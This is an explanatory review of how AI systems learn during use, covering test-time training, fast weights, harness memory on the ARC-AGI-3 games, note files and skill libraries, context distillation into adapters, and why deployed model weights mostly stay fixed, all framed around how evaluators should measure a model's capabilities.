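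Their main experiments used transformers trained on linear regression, a much narrower task than language. Implicit edits and real fine-tuning reduced the error in similar ways. Researchers dispute whether large models trained on ordinary text behave like this, and Shen, Mishra and Khashabi take up the question for pre-trained transformers in a 2024 position paper. So a prompt's effect on any one token is equivalent to some change in the weights, but no one has shown that language models learn from their prompts by anything like gradient descent.

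### What fast weights lose

If stored weights and stored activations can be the same thing, one might expect fast weights to do whatever a transformer's working memory does. TTT-E2E shows that they don't. In the largest test, Tandon and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights and compared them on books, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E predicted the text better than a transformer with full attention at every length, and at 128,000 tokens it processed the input 2.7 times as fast. Two leading fixed-memory designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind as the context grew. (Training was expensive, at 3.4 times the duration of ordinary training on short texts.)

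The results were very different when the model had to find one specific string in a long, irrelevant text. Tandon and colleagues tested this with a pass-key, a number and a long identifier. At 128,000 tokens, full attention found the string 99%, 86% and 64% of the time, while TTT-E2E found it 6%, 5% and 3% of the time. A model with the same 8,000-token attention window but no test-time training did about as well as TTT-E2E, at 7%, 5% and 5%. That window covers about 6% of the text, so TTT-E2E seems to have found the string only when it lay within the window, and the fast weights seem to have preserved almost nothing of strings outside it. Tandon and colleagues explain that the method compresses the text and leaves out details that seem irrelevant.

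In-Place Test-Time Training avoids some of this loss because it can keep full attention and add fast weights. Feng and colleagues gave a 4-billion-weight Qwen model the same additional training with and without their method, then tested both versions on RULER, a set of long-context tasks that includes finding strings. The version trained with the method scored 78.7% at 64,000 tokens, compared with 74.3% for the other version, and 77.0% compared with 74.8% at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens it scored slightly lower, 96.1% compared with 96.6%.

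TTT-E2E's better predictions come only partly from learning during the test. Its advantage over full attention was largest early in the text and was already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. At that stage the two models perform the same computation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that full attention's weights have to suit the whole text, while W₀ has to suit only the beginning because updates will adapt the weights to the rest. This makes it hard to measure what the weights can do on their own. An evaluator could freeze the model and test it, but W₀ was not designed to work without updates, and Hu's experiment shows that a model of this general type can do badly when its fast weights stop changing.

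### How far the equivalence goes

Some researchers who build these systems avoid calling what happens during reading "training". Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a successor to *Titans*, prefer "test time memorization", because the core weights stay the same and typically nothing carries over to a new context once the memory is cleared. *Nested Learning*, by contrast, treats pre-training as a form of in-context learning, with the whole training set as the context. Both usages are defensible, since "weight" and "activation" can be labels for the same stored state. So premise 1 of the evaluator's argument, that a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, can be true or false of the same system depending on which stored numbers one calls weights.

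But the equivalence covers only how a system turns inputs into outputs while the stored state exists, not how long that state lasts. If the system resets the earlier matrix (3,5) to 0 after the text, the query (1,0) will return 0 the next day. If the system saves the matrix, the query will return 3. The formulas for learning and for linear attention are the same in both cases, and only an instruction elsewhere in the software differs. Likewise, a developer can save a transformer's keys and values, or delete a fine-tuned adapter after one puzzle.

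The choice can matter a great deal. Tandon and colleagues mention a robot-control system with test-time training that improved much more when its developers left out the reset. An evaluator who reset the system before every trial would have tested the same architecture and learning rule but underestimated what the robot could do after a morning's work.

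## How much does carried memory change what a model with fixed weights can do?

A model with fixed weights can do far better at a task if the software around it, called the harness, keeps what the model has already worked out. The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, an interactive test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, at the same low reasoning effort, scored 17.5% with one harness and 98.0% with another.

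### Games without rules

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells and can click on a cell or take a few kinds of action with names like ACTION3. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. In ls20, for example, the player has to discover how to move, how keys and doors work, and that actions use up energy. Each game has several levels, and a player who learned nothing from the first will struggle with the second.

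People can solve all the games without special training, but language models could hardly play them at first. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC-AGI-3 reveals evidence one action at a time, whereas the older ARC puzzles present it all at once. A language model plays ARC-AGI-3 through a long series of separate calls. In each call, the harness sends the model the current state of the game, and the model returns an action. Observations and reasoning from earlier calls can affect the next action only if the harness includes them in the current call.

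The score depends on the number of actions, not on the amount of thinking between them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula. If a competent human needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is

min(1, (h/a)²)

The human action count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, and later levels count for more. The ratio of human to model actions is squared, so if the human took 10 actions and the model took 100, the model scores 1%, not 10%. The squaring also affects comparisons between harnesses. A model that takes 30 actions against the human's 10 scores 11%, and if better memory cuts this to 15 actions, it scores 44%. A fourfold gain can therefore come from solving the same level in half as many actions, without solving any more levels.

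### Two settings

OpenAI was surprised when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness.

Models like Sol write out private reasoning before they act, but the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch each turn. The harness also cut off the start of the history once it passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game Sol lost its early moves too.

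OpenAI changed both. It kept the private reasoning in the conversation, and Sol then thought for less time before each move and followed more coherent strategies. It also replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes the history when it gets too long instead of deleting the oldest part. This helped Sol retain what it had learned over longer runs. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

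The improvement came from what the new harness held, since it had hardly any more room than the old one. OpenAI changed the limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, but most of the text consisted of grids, in which each character is one token.

ARC Prize found a larger effect when it tested the next model on games it does not publish. This gives less reason to discount OpenAI's result, which came from testing its own model on games that anyone can play online.

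### The same model in two harnesses

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one call to the next and compacts long histories. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers (costs are to the nearest thousand dollars):

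| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

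The score depends heavily on effort in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, presumably because a model that remembers its conclusions doesn't need to reach them again on every move. The adapter also cost less at every effort level. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

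The bottom row is the most informative about which kind of memory matters. If "none" really switches off hidden reasoning, the adapter has little or no reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. In that case, most of the gain must come from how the adapter handles the game's history. In the Standard harness, the model also did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then did more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

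Astra's notes were good. It invented a compact notation for each game. One entry recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. Even so, Astra's best score with such notes was 34 points below its score in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none.

 

Newer models show the same pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, as Faisal reports, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The choice of harness also affects which model ranks first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2%, but ARC Prize also lists a score of 97.72% for it, evidently from an adapter, which is slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%.

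### Which score belongs to the model?

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness compares models fairly. Every model gets the same minimal interface and all the information it needs to solve each game, and has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under these conditions.

Elaborate harnesses also warrant caution because a programmer can put the solution into one. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the higher score mostly measured the programmer's understanding of the game.

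OpenAI replies that its two settings are nothing like this. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex run them that way. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions its users rarely encounter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states in a footnote to the 99.9% score that the settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

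François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, largely accepts the distinction. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but allows general-purpose settings that any customer can use. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

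TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a large gain. TNW attributes the 99.9% to "an assembled system" rather than to the model OpenAI sells.

OpenAI's argument is the stronger one for an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do. The adapter gives the model no information about the games. Everything in the model's memory came from its own reasoning or from the game it was playing, so there is little reason to worry that a prompt supplied the answer. An evaluator who relied only on Astra's score of 17.5% in the Standard harness would have seriously misjudged what it could do at low effort. The Standard harness does measure how well a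 model keeps notes when it can keep nothing else, and Fable 5.2's lead suggests that some models are better at this than others.

A common harness can also change between tests. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, it reworded the standard prompt to invite the model to carry context forward. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because this would have cost about $40,000.

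### Remembering the wrong thing

Carried memory can also preserve mistakes. In a game called ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept its theory, planned to click each target to fill it, and never recovered. ARC Prize takes this as evidence that a model can beat a level without understanding it.

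*Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a game-playing system built around written notes. Its first version called ChatGPT 5.1 twice per move. One call, the Observer, looked at the game and kept a list of guesses and a list of things it had figured out. The other, the Actor, read both lists and chose an action. This version solved the first two levels of the game ls20 and recorded 15 correct facts about the game. On the third level, it stopped updating its lists and repeated single actions for more than 100 turns.

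The second version had a more elaborate memory, which kept everything in a database, including a queue of things to learn: what each action does, how actions affect energy, and how to win. A separate call to a language model graded the system's understanding of the current topic from 1 to 10. At 8 or above, the system recorded its findings as established facts and moved on. It completed the queue in about 32 actions, compared with the 1,600 to 3,000 that Arjmandi estimates comparable systems need, but it solved no levels.

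Arjmandi attributes the failure to the step that compared successive images of the game. It misreported what had changed, the Observer built rules on those reports, and the grader scored the rules highly because they were consistent with one another. The database then presented them to the model as facts. The speed figure means little because the rules learned were false. Sensi is one developer's project and the successes come from a single game, but the failure is instructive because the memory system had no way to check whether a consistent set of notes was true.

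### From one game to the next task

All of this memory lasts for a single game, and the next game starts without it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the Standard harness as carrying notes "throughout the environment", its term for a game, and the adapter keeps its reasoning state within one long conversation. An evaluator can therefore still treat each game as a separate trial, much as when Akyürek and colleagues reset their model after every puzzle.

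There are few obstacles to keeping the notes for longer. In one experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra began with a program for navigation, then added one for combat, one for predicting the patrols, and one for checking its predictions against what happened. If the harness saved these programs for use in other games, they would form a skill library, a collection of procedures that an agent can reuse in later tasks.

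Several research systems carry text from task to task. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Suzgun and colleagues had a model keep a file of strategies and code snippets as it worked through a series of questions. The model revised the file after each question without seeing the correct answer. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4o, now an old model, solved 10% of these puzzles without the file and 99% with it. Once it had written a Python program that searched for the solution, it only had to reuse the program.

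The gain is so large because one short program solves every puzzle of this type. Most work can't be solved that way, and gains on more varied tasks are smaller. *ReasoningBank* (2025), by Ouyang and colleagues, describes an agent that judges its own attempts, draws general lessons from successes and failures, and looks up the relevant lessons when it starts a new task. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, this memory raised the success rates of three models by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points compared with no memory.

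Repeated rewriting can ruin a file of notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes an agent that had 18,282 tokens of notes and an accuracy of 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes. The paper's own system, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of separate entries and makes small additions and corrections instead of rewriting the whole. It beat strong baselines by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. OpenAI similarly says that each compaction in Codex can lose details, such as why a fix failed, so a new feature lets Astra keep running notes and search its earlier context windows.

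*SkillsBench* (2026) found no average benefit from notes, or "skills", that agents wrote for themselves before starting a task. It tested agents on 86 tasks in 11 fields without skills, with self-written skills, or with skills that people had curated. The curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, though the gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare, and agents did worse on some tasks.

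This is consistent with the Game of 24 result. The agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they could draw only on what they already knew, whereas GPT-4o's file recorded something that had come up during earlier puzzles. Notes seem to help when they contain results the model would otherwise have to work out again, or information from outside the model, but not when they only restate its general knowledge.

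### Lasting effects without new weights

Notes that a system keeps between tasks go on helping it even though its weights do not change, whereas test-time training on ARC puzzles changes the weights but the help does not last. An evaluator therefore cannot tell whether help will last by checking whether the weights changed.

Carried memory makes a frozen model harder to evaluate. The order of the questions matters, since GPT-4o's chance of solving a Game of 24 puzzle depended on whether it had already saved the program. The evaluator also can't assume that copies with the same weights will perform alike. A copy with the file solves almost all the puzzles, compared with one in ten for a copy without it. Their weights would be identical, and deleting the file would remove the advantage, unless a developer had since trained the model on the file's contents.

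The notes can also remain useful after the model is replaced. Weights from one network are usually useless in another with a different design, but any capable language model can read a page of instructions or run a saved program. If a company replaces the model inside an agent but keeps the agent's files, the new model may immediately be able to do things that it could not do when the evaluator tested it without those files.

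## When does what a system learns in use end up in its weights?

What a system learns in use enters its weights only when a person or an automated procedure trains the model on it. A file of notes stops helping a model as soon as the harness stops supplying it, so researchers have developed ways to train a model on the contents of its context and then remove the context. Some of these methods take minutes per document and others less than a second. Afterwards, the model often uses the knowledge less well than it did with the context available. The large AI companies still appear to keep their deployed models' weights fixed during conversations.

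### From a document to an adapter

Context distillation trains a model to answer without a document, such as the manual for a new coffee machine, the way it did when the document was in its context. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

1. A language model reads the manual and writes questions about it.
2. The original model, with weights θ, answers each question with the manual in its prompt. This is the teacher.
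3. A copy of the same model, the student, gets each question without the manual. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ_c, until it gives the teacher's answers about the same probability as the teacher did.
4. The developer keeps the student and puts the manual away.

Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the questions x and the teacher's answers y:

KL(P(y | x, c; θ) ‖ P(y | x; θ_c))

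The loss is zero when the student without the manual assigns the same probabilities as the teacher does with it. The targets come from the model itself, so nobody has to supply correct answers, but if the teacher misinterprets the manual, the student will learn the mistake. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) describes a variant that needs no questions. It splits a document at a sentence boundary, and the student learns to predict the second part as the teacher does after reading the first.

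Charakorn and colleagues tested the standard method on 100 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, using a model with 2 billion weights. With 100 questions per passage, the student reached 65% of the original model's score with the passage in its prompt. Each passage took more than ten minutes.

Whether the student or the teacher writes the training text also matters. In other kinds of distillation, students often learn better from their own attempts than from the teacher's. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) found the reverse for new facts. Training on the student's own attempts was least efficient when the document contained the most information the student could not have guessed, presumably because a student that has never seen a fact rarely writes anything close to it.

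Doc-to-LoRA, built by Charakorn and colleagues, avoids a separate training run for each document. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a common type of adapter that leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product BA of two much smaller matrices. Developers normally find A and B by training. Doc-to-LoRA instead generates them with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. The researchers trained the hypernetwork once, on a large collection of documents, to produce adapters that make the model answer as if the document were in its prompt. It can then turn a new document into an adapter in less than a second. On SQuAD, the model with the adapter achieved 82.5% of the score it gets with the passage in its prompt instead.

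Hypernetworks have had more trouble with many facts at once. In *Cortex*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a context's benefit remains after the context is removed. For example, if a model scores 20% without the context and 80% with it, an update that raises the score without the context to 65% recovers 45 of the 60 points, or 75%. By this measure, Doc-to-LoRA recovered 95% of the benefit for single facts but only 24% for a batch of facts. The generator in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) beats earlier ones but still does worse than a model with the full document in its context.

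### Self-written lessons and overnight training

SEAL, from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), gives the model more control over what it learns from. The model reads a passage and writes its own training text, called a self-edit, which is typically a list of the passage's implications. An ordinary training run on this text then updates an adapter. During development, reinforcement learning trains the model to write self-edits that lead to better answers.

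A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of questions about SQuAD passages correctly without seeing the passages. Training it on the passages raised its score only to 33.5%, while training it on its own lists of their implications raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning improved the lists, training on them gave 47.0%, slightly better than training on lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1. The facts were the same in every case, so a test based on training with the raw passages would have greatly underestimated what this model could absorb from them.

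Periodic consolidation trains what a system has learned into its weights on a schedule. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts from the day's conversations overnight, writes short conversations in which each fact might come up again, and trains an adapter on them. The adapter preserved 80.4% of the knowledge, compared with 36.8% after three rounds of compaction, which repeatedly summarizes the material. A searchable file of the original notes, which was not part of this comparison, might have done much better than the summaries.

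Other consolidation systems use the fast weights discussed earlier. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), a model passes over its recent context several times and stores it in fast weights before clearing its working memory. More passes improved performance, especially on problems that needed deeper reasoning. A separate paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), adds a consolidation phase to Hope, the model whose memory blocks update at several speeds.

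Zhang and colleagues' system, Cortex, adds a few new units to the model's MLPs for each update and freezes those it added earlier. It also retrains the model on old questions, using new answers from the pre-update model. After a 14-billion-parameter model had learned 50 facts one at a time, it retained 88.9% of the benefit of having those facts in context and 99.8% of its performance on other tests.

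### Harder to use in the weights

*Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to store a document, testing each on the same documents. The tests used a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights and five sets of questions on subjects from patient records to technical support. The trained versions all learned by distillation from the same synthetic questions. Two of the methods store a document as keys and values, the contents of a transformer's working memory, and don't change the weights.

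| Where the document is | Average score | Score on financial reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (question only) | 24.9 | 2.9 |
| In the prompt | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| In compressed keys and values | 73.4 | 66.4 |
| In trained keys and values | 70.6 | 62.7 |
| In a LoRA adapter | 64.5 | 49.0 |
| In the whole set of weights | 59.8 | 41.6 |

The loss was largest on the financial reports, where the model had to pick out exact figures and calculate with them. Averaging the LoRA adapters for three retrieved technical-support documents also lowered the score, to 23.5 from 57.4 with a single adapter.

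Knowledge in the weights also supports deduction less well than the same knowledge in context, as Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) found in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on made-up facts, including descriptions of fictional celebrities. The model learned to go from a name to a description. When they gave it the description and asked for the name, it failed, even with 16 attempts. This failure is known as the reversal curse. The same model did far better with the training documents in its context. It had similar trouble combining two facts, as in concluding that dogs are warm-blooded from "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". (The real test used invented names, so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew.)

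Chaudhry and colleagues then trained the model to reason at length about what it had stored. On problems that required combining facts, the model in some cases did about as well as it did with the documents in context, and the improvement carried over to a second set of facts that was not used in the reasoning training. Pure reversals remained difficult. When asked who swam with the Kraken, the model went through the celebrities it remembered, recalled each one's description and checked it against the question. This works only if the model recalls the right name, and its checks were unreliable.

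Moving a fact from the prompt to the weights can remove abilities that depended on it. An evaluator who tested only whether the model could recite the celebrities' descriptions would miss the loss.

### Lower loss without recall

A model may not even be able to recite what it was trained on. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) invented access codes that could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data. They gave each model a sentence stating a code, took a single training step on a LoRA adapter, removed the sentence and asked for the code. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, asking directly, in different words and after a delay.

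The three models' loss fell by 0.97 to 1.22 on the original sentences and by 0.50 to 0.67 on the correct answers to direct questions, so by the usual measures they had learned something. But in 48 tests per model, none of them produced a correct code in reply to any form of the question.

The two results are compatible because loss and free recall measure different things. To compute the loss on an answer, researchers use teacher forcing, which means they feed the model the correct answer one token at a time and record the probability it gives to each correct next token. In free recall the model has to produce the tokens itself, and in this experiment it always chose the likeliest one. A fall of 0.5 in the loss makes a token about 1.65 times as probable. If the right token goes from 1% to 1.65% while a wrong one stays at 20%, the loss improves but the answer doesn't change.

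With a stronger update, the smallest model did give the right code in answer to 35 of 48 direct questions and 26 of 48 rephrased ones. But it passed only 14 of 144 checks that its answers to unrelated questions were unaffected, down from 141. Song and colleagues also tried correcting a code. In all 72 cases, the model gave neither the old code nor the new one after the one-step update. When they instead replaced the old entry in a text memory, the model gave only the new code in 68 cases. Text memory also had failures. A simple search found the right note every time in an easy test, but never ranked it first when the researchers added misleading notes.

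One training step is a very weak update, so the experiment doesn't show that weights can't store a fact stated once. It shows that a falling loss is poor evidence that they have. Song and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels of evidence:

- **Stream or domain adaptation:** the model gets better at predicting nearby text, handling long contexts or earning a reward.
- **Bridge evidence:** tests indicate that the model's internal state has stored or compressed some information, but not that a user could rely on it later.
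- **Deployment-time learning:** a fact, preference or correction that a user mentions once changes what the model does later. It should work after the original text is gone, when the user rephrases the question, and when newer information conflicts with it, without damage to unrelated answers.

They applied this scale to 24 papers available by April 2026, giving each the highest level that its own experiments supported. They rated TTT layers, TTT-E2E and In-Place Test-Time Training as stream adaptation, and SEAL as bridge evidence. Most of the evidence did not demonstrate deployment-time learning, and many of the papers never claimed that it did. The problem arises when later work cites a lower loss as proof that an assistant can remember its user. The 24 papers came from a targeted search, so the audit doesn't measure how common this problem is.

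The scale is useful for judging newer systems. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that makes adapters for a model with 284 billion weights. With nothing in its context, the adapted model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents, about 22 percentage points more than the original. The model's size is impressive, but the test used teacher forcing, and Song and colleagues' codes show why that result doesn't establish whether the model can recall the text freely. The evidence for Cortex is stronger in this respect because Zhang and colleagues had the model write out its answers. They also rephrased the questions, asked for further inferences from each fact, and checked whether nearby facts had stayed the same.

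### A system that chooses its own updates

In all these methods, a developer decides in advance how the model will learn. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) leaves that decision to the system. The system receives a stream of questions and can answer each one with the original model, load an adapter from its library, or train a new adapter with one of five methods, including SEAL and Akyürek and colleagues' training on worked examples. Some methods need several related questions, so the system can also set material aside until it has enough. The library grows as the system adds new adapters, while the original weights stay frozen.

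The system learned to make these choices before the test, first from demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for beating the original model. It began the 176-question test with an empty library and answered 51.0% of the questions correctly, up from 25.6% for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. Lu and Kankanhalli had chosen most of the questions because some form of test-time training helped with them, so the gain on ordinary questions would probably be smaller.

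No single method would have done as well as Agentic-TTT. Using SEAL every time raised accuracy on questions about passages from 4.0% to 46.7% but lowered accuracy in mathematics from 52.6% to 15.8%. Over three runs, Agentic-TTT corrected 141 wrong answers and made 7 right ones wrong. It was less reliable with other models, and made a Llama model worse at mathematics and coding.

When the system writes its final answer, it receives only the question, with no notes or worked examples from earlier in the stream. Any benefit from earlier questions therefore comes through the adapters. In the three runs, the system answered 100 questions with adapters it had already built. The adapters helped with 61 of these questions and harmed one. As with carried notes, the order of the questions matters, and a copy of the original weights without the adapter library would not reproduce the system's answers.

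### What companies have deployed

Products have changed much less than the research. An article in Transformer from around the start of 2026 describes deployed models as frozen. It also reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought continual learning mattered less than people supposed, and argued that simply scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

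Research published later in 2026 still treats frozen weights as normal. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, from May, calls repeated compaction the dominant way deployed coding assistants manage memory. Lu and Kankanhalli wrote in October that a network's parameters are typically frozen after deployment. These general descriptions give no sign that a widely used chatbot rewrites its weights as people talk to it, though the researchers may not know what each company does internally.

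Companies change weights between conversations. Google's Vertex AI platform lets business customers adapt Gemini with LoRA, and developers revise deployed models in successive versions, as Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Learning in Transition*. A company could even train its coding assistant on the suggestions that users accept and reject, and release a new version every few hours. What people do with the product would then end up in its weights the same day. But each version would be an ordinary frozen model, so a programmer who corrected it during a conversation would not change the version she was using.

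If new versions come out often, premise 1 of the evaluator's argument still holds, since a prompt doesn't change the weights of the version she is testing. But her result goes out of date quickly, because the same product name may refer to different weights later the same day. If the weights change during the conversation instead, her own questions may alter the model before she has finished testing it.

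### Why most deployed weights stay fixed

One reason is catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that reduces its errors on a new task can increase them on old ones. Ideally, training would keep the total loss low across all the tasks so far, but the developer may no longer have the data from the earlier ones. In SEAL, performance on earlier passages declined gradually as the model trained on new ones. Studies reviewed by Hou and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can damage reasoning, reading comprehension, instruction following and safety training. A developer could not assume that the results of safety tests done before release still held after many such updates.

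According to one study in Hou and colleagues' review, some forgetting is "spurious", meaning that the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task, and the loss can be reversed. Training can thus turn an ability that a model shows into a latent one. A model can also forget without any change to its weights. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that their trained keys and values lowered scores on general tests by 6%, and by 13% in coding.

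The results for Cortex show that rehearsal and separate adapters reduce the damage, but even Cortex had trouble with precise changes. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions about particular people, scores fell by roughly 9 to 20 points out of 100 on closely related questions that the models should still have answered.

Another obstacle is the cost of serving many users. A company with frozen weights can use the same copy of a model for many users at once. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Latent Context Compilation*, point out that training a user's context into the weights makes it harder to handle simultaneous requests and rules out standard ways of reusing earlier computation. They use an adapter to compress a document into a short set of keys and values, then discard the adapter. *Internalizer* keeps its adapters and swaps them in for each request, which may be practical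 when many people ask about the same document but is less attractive if every user needs a different adapter.

If users share the weights, they also share the effects of each update. One person's private information could appear in another's answers, and one person's false statement could mislead everyone. Transformer notes that even well-meaning users would probably make a model forget its original training if it updated often enough. In Song and colleagues' experiment, an update strong enough to teach a few access codes disrupted most unrelated answers. On a shared model, that disruption would affect every user. Giving each user a separate adapter would limit the damage to that user, but the company would then be running a different model for each user, and an evaluation of the original would not exactly cover any of them.

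## Is help that lasts the same as help that adds something new?

Whether help lasts does not determine whether it adds something new. Some permanent changes to a model's weights seem to give it little that it lacked, while a book in the prompt can enable a model to translate a language it has hardly seen, but only until the session ends. Both kinds of case are problems for the evaluator's argument, which associates prompting with revealing abilities and fine-tuning with possibly building them.

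### Very small updates

Suppose a model scores 30% on a task and a fully fine-tuned copy scores 70%. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how few parameters a developer has to train to close a gap like this. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap, which in this example would mean a score of up to 50%. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it, for a score of 68%. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families. In the paper's simplified explanation, the model already has the knowledge for the task, and each trained parameter helps it reach that knowledge.

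*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs far fewer trained numbers. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, it first splits an existing weight matrix W₀ into three factors, USVᵀ, which capture the matrix's main directions. It then changes the matrix by

ΔW = US(v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

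The matrices P₁ to Pₙ are random and fixed, so training sets only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, and n can be as low as 1. The updates often perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning, but only with reinforcement learning on large models. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* concludes that this "calls into question what is actually learned".

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits in total, as much as 26 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold a course in mathematics, so nearly everything the model uses to solve the problems must come from the original weights or the problems themselves.

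A small update can still add something new. The rule of the ARC puzzle Color the Boxes assigns one of ten colours to each of six positions, which takes about 20 bits to record. No model could know that assignment without seeing the puzzle, and 13 parameters are more than enough to store it. The size of an update limits how much information it can add, but a small size is stronger evidence against new mathematics than against a new fact.

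### Rewards without answers

Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's scores without using the correct answers. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. TTRL more than doubled the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on a set of difficult school competition problems.

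If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and spreads its other answers over many different mistakes, the right answer wins the vote and training makes it more likely. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, training strengthens the mistake. TTRL seems mainly to make a model more consistent. But the model may still gain something without outside answers, just as a mathematician who spends a week alone with a problem may find a new theorem without receiving any new facts.

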